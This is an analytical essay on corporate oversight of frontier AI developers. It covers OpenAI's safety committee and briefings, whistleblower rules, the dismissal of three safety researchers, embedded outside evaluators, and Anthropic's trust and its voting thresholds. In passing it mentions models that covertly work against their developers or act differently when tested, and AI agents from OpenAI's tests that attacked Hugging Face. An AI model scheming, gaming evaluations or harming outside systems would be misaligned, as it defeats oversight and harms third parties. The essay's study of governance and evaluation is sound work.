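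Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, replied that the company was disappointed to see Toner return to these issues. He pointed to WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, but that explains little about what the directors knew in 2022. Altman addressed that more directly, disagreeing with Toner's recollection and saying OpenAI had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and had discussed its release plans with the board.

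Both accounts could be true if the directors had heard about the plans in general but not about this launch. OpenAI's executives did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation, so they may not have thought the launch worth telling the directors about separately. The present arrangement has a similar weakness, because company leaders brief the committee on each "major" release and presumably judge which releases are major.

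The directors' other complaints concern GPT-4. Twice they learned that it lacked some of the joint safety board's approvals, once from an employee in a hallway and once because Toner asked for proof. The regular briefings had not covered this either time.

### What employees can report

Engineers and testers often know about a problem long before a director does. Under one of the two reporting procedures in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an allegation of misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety policy, can lead to an investigation with documents and interviews. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee.

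OpenAI gives a lighter review to concerns that a model is unsafe or a safeguard is too weak, and does not consider this review a formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

Under this procedure, an employee's warning about the executives reaches the committee only if the company's compliance team forwards it. Some filtering is reasonable, since part-time directors cannot read every complaint. But the team could also send the committee a short list of the concerns it has closed, so that members could ask about any that worried them.

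OpenAI's employees may also report to a regulator, Congress or the California Attorney General without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still bar staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected reports. Speaking to a journalist or an outside evaluator is therefore much riskier than speaking to an official. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. In it, OpenAI also warns staff in the European Union that the law there protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

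OpenAI's rules for departing employees used to be harsher. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the exit agreement. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares that were probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public in 2024.

OpenAI is more open about its procedure than several competitors. The whistleblower support group AIWI noted in its review of the new policy that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

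Whistleblower rules, some of them now backed by state law, cannot keep a board well informed by themselves, because they depend on an employee who notices the problem and is willing to risk a career to report it. But they do make it harder for executives to count on a bad test result staying hidden.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

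OpenAI said at first that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October the company said "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

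Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person, not in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They write that Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over keeping AI models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive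 details from documents before sharing them. All three denied leaking information about Astra's design to The Information.

They made three requests:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for retreating from it.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and stop developments that weaken this ability for as long as safety depends on it.
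- It should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

The researchers and OpenAI agree that Korbak was in close contact with METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company and that Wang opened the email. The researchers dispute that this broke the rules. The letter describes the policies for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time", while OpenAI calls its policies clear. A dated copy of the rules would do much to settle the dispute, but neither side has published one.

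OpenAI may have fair reasons to say little, because details could reveal the information it was trying to protect. The researchers want to clear their names, but they have made specific claims that OpenAI could rebut, while OpenAI has given them nothing specific to answer. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a warning about self-policing. That conclusion does not require assuming the worst about OpenAI's motives, since the company investigated its own employees and then declined to explain the result.

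The Safety and Security Committee has a direct interest in the case, since OpenAI had said the committee would oversee the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI then dismissed METR's technical contact about a month after METR published its report. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees now have a reason to tell outsiders less. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

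As far as outsiders know, the committee has not answered the letter. It could examine the evidence and announce whether it was satisfied, without publishing confidential details. It could also ask the company not to dismiss employees who give evidence to it or to outside assessors without its consent. Such a rule might delay some justified dismissals, but the company could suspend the employee's access to its systems in the meantime.

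### Why assessors moved inside the company

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI had supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing a nearly finished model is not enough. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which outsiders cannot judge from the model alone. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

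Developers also controlled what evaluators could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR sent each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

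In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

### The four assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and the assessors' own announcements show that the four organisations' tasks differ considerably.

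| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring is planned |
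| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce's staff have wider access at OpenAI than outsiders usually get, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it is not equivalent to an employee's. They can read models' raw reasoning, many records of earlier training and tests, and safety case documents, and they can use at least one unreleased model. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

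Employee interviews are more restricted. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such programmes exist yet.

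Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the public from gossip and honest mistakes. But an employee who thinks the executives are hiding something would need the company to confirm it, or enough evidence for Apollo to prove it another way. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. After the October dismissals, an employee who had not been approved would need some courage even to approach an assessor.

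Transluce takes disagreements over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI and then to the executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It may also raise concerns with the committee directly. This improves on an arrangement in which the communications department had to approve the result, but in a six-week project the right would matter only if the committee's members responded quickly.

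OpenAI's protocol for the assessments addresses conflicts of interest with disclosure rules and cooling-off periods, which presumably restrict moves between the assessors and the company. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for conflicts, so the company being assessed checks its assessors' independence. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers the computing. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments either, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

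Overseers in such a small field may have conflicts of interest besides money. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI on training meant to stop models from scheming. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz counts the refusal in Goodfire's favour but thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. The comparison seems right, since Goodfire's main readers are the researchers whose models it studies.

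OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, but may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. Apollo expects some of the worst dangers to arise in such unreleased models.

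The Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, which gives the directors evidence that executives have not summarised. This comes closest to having an assessor who reports to a board, but only partly achieves it. OpenAI's management agreed the questions, controls the access and sees the report before publication, and nothing in Transluce's announced terms requires a release to wait for its findings. If the committee itself hired Transluce, it could set the questions and ask for the answers before a launch.

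The programme partly meets the dismissed researchers' first request. They had feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but it did not. They had also feared much narrower access for auditors, and Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling separate commitments, the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, so the first phase may be a cautious start.

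### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic made its promise first. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will accept embedded evaluators even if competitors do not. Anthropic wants the industry to act together on the other steps for slowing AI development.

Outsiders such as METR had already read Anthropic's risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in who reviews them. It is less clear who the embedded evaluators will report to. The trustees' consent helps keep Anthropic from choosing a friendly reviewer, but it does not ensure that the trustees hear about a problem before management has prepared its answer. Anthropic could give the trustees and the board's safety and risk committee a right to meet the evaluators without executives present. This would cost almost nothing and would help overseers who are not AI experts learn which questions to ask.

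Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions. At both companies, the findings' influence depends on whether a body with power over a release receives them in time to use them.

### The case for internal audit

Embedded assessors leave after a few weeks or months, but internal auditors are permanent employees who check whether a company follows its own rules. In a well-run audit department, the head reports findings to a committee of the board and deals with an executive only on administrative matters. The committee approves the department's plan and budget, and executives cannot dismiss the head without the committee's agreement.

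At an AI developer, auditors would compare the results in a briefing with the original test records, check that the safeguards described to the board were switched on, and look for an approval dated before each launch. They would not decide whether a model was safe. The check for dated approvals would have exposed the gaps in GPT-4's approvals without a chance meeting in a hallway.

Auditors should not design the tests or safeguards, because they would then be checking their own work. They also need protection from reorganisations like the disputed break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the break-up came five months after the company recruited the team's leader from Anthropic. If the power to reorganise the auditors belonged only to a board committee, the directors would at least know about such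 a change before it happened.

Ten auditors at the salary OpenAI offered for a head of preparedness would cost $5.5 million a year, about 5 percent of the cost of a one-week delay in the earlier illustration. The developer should pay them in cash, not shares.

Internal auditors could check whether staff had followed a test procedure, but outside assessors would still have to judge whether the tests were any good. A yearly audit plan would be too slow for a developer that releases models every few weeks, though a small team could check a few fixed items before every major release and leave longer investigations for the months between. Some employees might also speak less freely to colleagues who report to the board.

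## Who can overrule or dissolve the overseers

A board committee with its own auditors, budget and access to test results may still lose a dispute over a release if somebody else can remove its members. If investors have that power, they may dismiss members who refuse to approve a model once the refusal becomes expensive, and members who expect this may never refuse. But the company has no remedy for the committee's mistakes if nobody can dismiss its members. They could hold back a model that hospitals need to defend their computers, or spend the company's money on a cause of their own.

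At OpenAI, only the nonprofit Foundation's board can give up the shares that let it appoint the company's directors, so investors have no formal override. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter, who draw much of their evidence from an ice cream company, prefer Anthropic's approach.

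### Ben & Jerry's

In 2000, the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its political campaigns. Unilever agreed that a board of independent directors, who would choose their own successors, would protect the brand's social mission and could override Unilever to do so. The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

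In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel occupies and would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, which sold there. Unilever, which had objected to ending the licence, said publicly the same day that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, said the directors had never approved that promise and that Unilever had broken the 2000 agreement by publishing it.

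Customers who supported Israel boycotted Unilever's products, and several American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8 percent in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, cutting its market value by at least $20 billion. That is about 60 times the $326 million Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's. The boycott probably did not cause the whole fall, because Unilever warned of rising costs in the same week and made an unpopular bid for a consumer health business six months later.

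The Israeli manufacturer sued to keep its licence. In June 2022 Unilever gave it the right to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories. The independent directors argued that Unilever needed their approval, and Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever, its parent company, in July. A federal judge refused to block the sale, finding that Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December, leaving the sale in place.

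Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of silencing the company's statements about the war in Gaza. It later accused Unilever of removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025. Unilever then separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which inherited the independent board. In December 2025 Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made Mittal ineligible to continue. The limit let the new owner change the membership of a board that appoints its own members.

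### The argument for an investor override

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that overseers whom investors cannot remove may harm the investors and also bring about the opposite of what the overseers wanted. Before 2021, Ben & Jerry's Israeli manufacturer needed the brand's permission to keep selling, but by 2022 it had permanent permission. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors dismissed Sam Altman and then lost their own seats. He told Gioino that Altman is still there, the board members who cared about safety are gone, and overall safety seems to have suffered.

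Their remedy is an override that investors can use if they are nearly unanimous. By their account, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried does not expect investors to use this power often. He says trustees who know the limit can push the company in a certain direction, but if investors strongly dislike a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off". He also likes that the trust has narrower powers than OpenAI's Foundation, since it elects most of the board while the Foundation appoints all of it.

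The sample has only three companies, and Anthropic's override has never been tested. A broader definition could also include large Danish companies, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, that foundations with self-perpetuating boards have controlled for generations. Fried and Reiter can reasonably leave these out, because the foundations own much of the business and rarely ask other investors to give up profit for a mission. But the Danish cases show that directors can stay outside investors' control for a long time without disaster.

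Fried says other companies might copy Anthropic if its arrangement works for 10 or 15 years. Ben & Jerry's would have passed that test, since its board and Unilever coexisted for 21 years before their public break. The board may have had many small successes in that time that outsiders didn't notice. The two sides may also have avoided public conflict only because the directors had not yet asked for anything expensive.

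The claim that the overseers defeated themselves also depends on a guess about what would have happened if they had not acted. If the Ben & Jerry's directors had stayed silent, the ice cream would still have been on sale in the territories. They ended up in a worse legal position, but the ice cream was about as available as it would have been anyway. At OpenAI, the new board's safety committee gained the authority to delay releases within a year of Altman's return, and Paul Christiano joined it three months after Fried's interview. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have given a committee that authority without the crisis. Fried's verdict on the departed directors is fair, but it was too early to conclude that safety oversight had ended with them.

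No one had formal power to override either board, but Unilever overruled one and OpenAI's employees overruled the other. This partly supports Fried and Reiter, because an agreed procedure with a known threshold might do less damage than a secret sale or a mass resignation, and it would let both sides judge how far they could go. But neither board could do whatever it wanted, which weakens their picture of overseers with unlimited power.

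The effort needed for an override matters a good deal for release decisions. The 5 percent of Anthropic in its Public Benefit Fund was worth about $70 billion at the offer price, which values the whole company at roughly $1.4 trillion. The $800 million cost of an eight-week delay, in the earlier illustration, is less than 0.06 percent of that. Stockholders would be unlikely to organise a near-unanimous vote over such a sum, but they might over a year-long halt, when the overseers would most need protection.

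A waiting period would ease the dilemma. If a vote to end the trust took effect only after six months, stockholders could still remove trustees who were doing lasting harm, but could not use the vote to rush out a disputed model. The override Fried and Reiter describe has no such delay.

### How stockholders could change Anthropic's trust

The rules are in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (its charter) and the trust agreement. Anyone can get the charter from the State of Delaware, but the trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026.

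In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* published the thresholds in the charter of the time. One route needed a majority of the founders' voting shares together with majorities of other groups, including the holders of Series A preferred stock, an early class of investors' shares. The thresholds were due to rise after the trust gained its full powers. By late 2025 a change required 85 percent of all voting stock, or else all three of the following:

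- 75 percent of the founders' shares
- half of the Series A preferred stock
- 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock

AI Lab Watch noted that the 2024 charter also required the consent of at least 75 percent of the board, which is six directors on a board of seven. The trust elects four of the seven, so at least three of its own appointees would have to vote to weaken it. If this condition still applies, it may protect the trust better than any stockholder threshold, because the trustees can replace most of their appointees before they vote. The trustees may be unable to remove the "designated" director, but that director and the three elected by the founders would provide only four of the six votes needed.

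It is less certain that these thresholds let anyone overrule the trustees. In the charter as it stood in early October 2026, loops found no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust. The charter did allow the trust's share to be turned into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent as well as the supermajorities. On that reading, any stockholder override must be in the trust agreement, with its own threshold. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* described the same difficulty two years earlier. One article of the charter seemed to let stockholders and directors amend the trust's powers, while another seemed to forbid Anthropic from taking them away as long as the trust's share existed. Lichtenberg reports that this share has no expiry date.

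### The arithmetic after the listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed who votes and may have changed the threshold. The 85 percent route could have survived, but the second route of late 2025 cannot have survived in its old form, because two of its three groups held preferred stock and all five classes in the new structure are common stock.

If an override requires 85 percent of all general votes, it can't pass without the founders, because their Class F share carries 50.1 percent. Even with the founders' support, it would need another 34.9 percent, which is about 70 percent of the Class A votes. A different threshold, or a different rule on which votes count, would change the result a great deal.

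| Threshold for an override | Class A votes needed if the founders' share votes for it | If the founders' share votes against it |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent of all general votes | About 70 percent | It fails |
| 75 percent of all general votes | About 50 percent | It fails |
| Two-thirds of all general votes | About 33 percent | It fails |
| 85 percent of Class A votes only | 85 percent | 85 percent, because the founders' share does not count |

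The founders also own about 1.68 billion Class A shares together. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent of the company and Google's at 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares. These stakes and the Public Benefit Fund's 5 percent, about a third of the company in total, are excluded from the vote count. The founders would then have roughly 15 percent of the Class A votes. Under the 85 percent rule for all general votes, they would need about 65 percent of the other Class A votes.

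That threshold would still be hard to reach. If it counts all possible votes, not only those cast, a stockholder who doesn't vote in effect votes to keep the trust. If holders of a fifth of the Class A shares did not vote, about 87 percent of the rest would have to agree.

If the founders could not agree, the Class F vote would follow the split among Class A holders. An override supported by 70 percent of Class A votes would then get only 70 percent overall and fail. Public investors have almost no influence on ordinary votes at Anthropic, but here a little over 30 percent of the Class A votes could block the override and preserve the trust.

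Under the rule that counts only Class A shares, the founders' estimated 15 percent is about enough to block a change. Their pledge to give away most of their shares would reduce their stake to about 3 percent. They might keep some influence over the shares they donate, since *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

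This changes Fried and Reiter's argument. They wrote before the founders' Class F share became public, and they expected the trustees to be careful not to upset investors. If that share counts in an override, outside investors cannot threaten the trust on their own, and the trustees have more reason to worry about the founders. The trustees would then be better protected from a fund manager who wants a quick launch than from Anthropic's chief executive, who is one of the seven founders.

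Employees may also have a part in this. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes employees' planned Class E stock as carrying tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes it as carrying votes on specified protections. One known use of these votes is for the designated board seat. If Class E stock also has a vote on changes to the trust, Mowshowitz would be right without qualification that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The override that was supposed to protect investors would then have passed from them to people who work at the company.

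### Was the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman made the case against the trust on AI Lab Watch in 2024, when outsiders knew much less about it. He argued that they could not judge the stockholders' power to change the trust without knowing what percentages of shares this required. In his view, a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might easily hold enough. Trustees who feared losing their powers might also avoid doing anything stockholders disliked, even without a vote.

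He also suspected that the percentages were embarrassing, because Anthropic had not published them even though doing so would have almost no downside for the company. He accepted that some other group might need power over the trustees, including the power to remove them, but he objected to the secrecy.

The inference that a company keeps its terms private because they are embarrassing looks weaker now. The charter's thresholds turned out to be demanding when people could read them, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* called the absence of anything bad a small positive sign. Companies also keep such agreements private out of habit, whether or not the terms are embarrassing.

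The October 2026 prospectus settled an early worry about Amazon and Google by showing that their shares carry no general vote. It also confirmed that the trust has the right to elect most of the board, which in 2024 was partly a promise. Another early worry was that the company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. An independent person told the blog AI Lab Watch that this was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. The blog had not verified this, but it fits how purpose trusts work.

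No filing can settle Stein-Perlman's central doubt about whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Popular AI notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, which limits what anyone should expect of them. The trust is no longer powerless in the sense Stein-Perlman feared in 2024, but nobody has seen it use its power against the wishes of the founders, who are now the most important stockholders.

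### Overriding without a vote

Suppliers can put pressure on overseers without holding any votes. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If Anthropic's directors held back a model and sales then missed a target, the contract would let Google withhold the money without threatening anyone or expressing a view on the model. The listing reduced this exposure. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which left $10 billion of its conditional financing still to come.

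The chipmaker AMD has up to $2.5 billion left to invest in Anthropic as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's products. Other contracts set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent for computing equipment. Zinner points out that having these rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Anthropic's cash should help it resist. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, well under what it kept from the listing and the private sale. It could therefore make those payments even if its sales stopped, though it would also have salaries and other costs. The later years are harder, because its commitments total roughly $900 billion and borrowing would add to them. If Anthropic used all $42 billion of the financing that Broadcom offers at 9 percent, the first year's interest would add about $3.8 billion to the debt.

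Staff can also override a board by leaving, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. If five of Anthropic's seven founders left, their special share would disappear after 90 days, and the remaining stockholders could reach an 85 percent threshold without them. The founders would lose their formal power over the trust, though the informal pressure of their departure might still work if enough researchers went with them. People who leave can also continue their work somewhere with no overseers. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both founded AI companies after OpenAI, and Gioino reports that neither adopted a structure of this kind.

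A company can also change who can overrule its overseers by creating new shares. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' new class of shares. The trust kept its four seats, but the new class changed who would have to agree to an override, without any vote on the trust itself.

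To guard against a sudden change of control, the 2024 charter required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the voting power. The paper *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* argues for a trigger of 2 percent, but acknowledges uncertainty about what that would cost the company. It is doubtful whether issuing a new share with 50.1 percent of the votes counts as a sale or transfer. Five days would also give the trustees very little time to act, given that in 2026 they left a single board seat empty for over five months.

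## Who can enforce the promises: attorneys general, courts and legislation

A right such as the trust's five days' notice has little force unless someone can sue when the company ignores it. Courts hear only people with standing, which roughly means that their own legal rights are at stake. Someone injured by a dangerous model might sue for damages afterwards, but hardly anyone outside a developer has standing to enforce its safety promises before harm occurs.

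| Promise | Who could probably go to court | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 commitments on its safety committee | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | They may not hear of a breach, or may choose not to sue. |
| OpenAI's contract giving the committee an approval right | The OpenAI Foundation, and perhaps an attorney general if the Foundation does nothing | Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they would be suing. |
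| The public benefit purpose of OpenAI or Anthropic | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Most of them gain from faster releases. |
| Anthropic's trust agreement | Anthropic and some long-standing stockholders; the trustees, for their own rights | These are mainly the people the trust is supposed to restrain. |
| A published safety framework | A state, if its law makes the company follow the framework | The company writes the framework. |
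| A voluntary pledge, such as admitting outside evaluators | Usually nobody, unless the pledge misled the public | A company can change its mind honestly. |

### Charities and public benefit corporations

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. American states give this role to their attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice says its attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere.

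The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI adds to these powers. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also pay for any experts the state hires to review such a change. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The agreement names no fines, so the state would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply.

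Releasing a model does not require the 21 days' notice. OpenAI must send the state the unpublished contract on the committee's approval right, so Bonta's office should know more than the public about what the committee can block. But if executives released a model over the committee's objection, the office might find out only if a director or employee reported the release.

The public has even less power over a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the company's public benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

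Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, 2 percent was worth about $19 billion. At the closing price on 20 November, a stockholder needed only about 22,500 shares, which many pension funds could buy. OpenAI has not listed, so its stockholders still need 2 percent.

Winning would be much harder, because the statute protects directors whose decision was informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. An investor could also use the same right to complain that Anthropic had held a model back too long.

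### Enforcing Anthropic's trust

No charity controls Anthropic, so the attorneys general lack the special power over it that they have over OpenAI's nonprofit. Instead, the company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues did not say how large a stake stockholders need or how long they must have held it, and Anthropic may have changed the terms before its listing.

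These enforcers have good reason to sue trustees who go too far, for example by replacing directors over a safety dispute that most investors think trivial, but much less reason to sue trustees who do too little. An early investor who cared about safety might sue over inaction, but members of the public could not.

The trustees are in a better position if the company defies them. They hold the Class T stock, so they could presumably sue if Anthropic refused to seat a director they had elected. Delaware's courts have a fast procedure for disputes over who is a director, but no comparable one for disputes over whether a model is ready for release.

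### Elon Musk's lawsuit

The most prominent attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding promises came from Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Two main claims reached trial. Musk alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had used charitable assets for something other than their purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly kept the benefit. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

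After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the claims had expired because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit business began in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case early over the timing, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

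The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed both claims as filed too late under a three-year limit (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). She also suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026)). It is unclear whether he has done so.

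OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the result substantive because it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed that the jury had made no finding on the charitable trust. The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its donors, whether the Foundation really controls the company, or whether the safety committee can stop a release. It also does not prevent the attorneys general from bringing their own case.

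A time limit makes it harder to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. Each step may seem too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the result is obvious, the first steps may be too old to challenge. The trial was still useful because it produced most of the sworn evidence about OpenAI's board and its safety committee.

### What the attorneys general have done

Bonta has acted against OpenAI, but he does not seem to have needed the powers he kept in 2025. At the end of September 2026 he served the company with an investigative subpoena in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate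 safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The suit calls the company a "public nuisance" (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

What OpenAI's staff knew will matter a great deal. According to Not For Private Gain, they connected suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". An internal server crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

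A state can accuse any company of deception or public nuisance, whether or not a charity controls it. The lawsuit is therefore good evidence that OpenAI faces outside enforcement, but weak evidence that anyone will enforce the 2025 commitments. It is unclear whether the complaint also relies on the memorandum. The lawsuit could still reveal a lot about the committee if the court makes OpenAI hand over records of what committee members knew.

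Delaware's attorney general is not publicly known to have acted against OpenAI in 2026, and neither attorney general is known to have responded to the dismissal of the three safety researchers. They may have raised the dismissals privately, since the California agreement provides for regular meetings.

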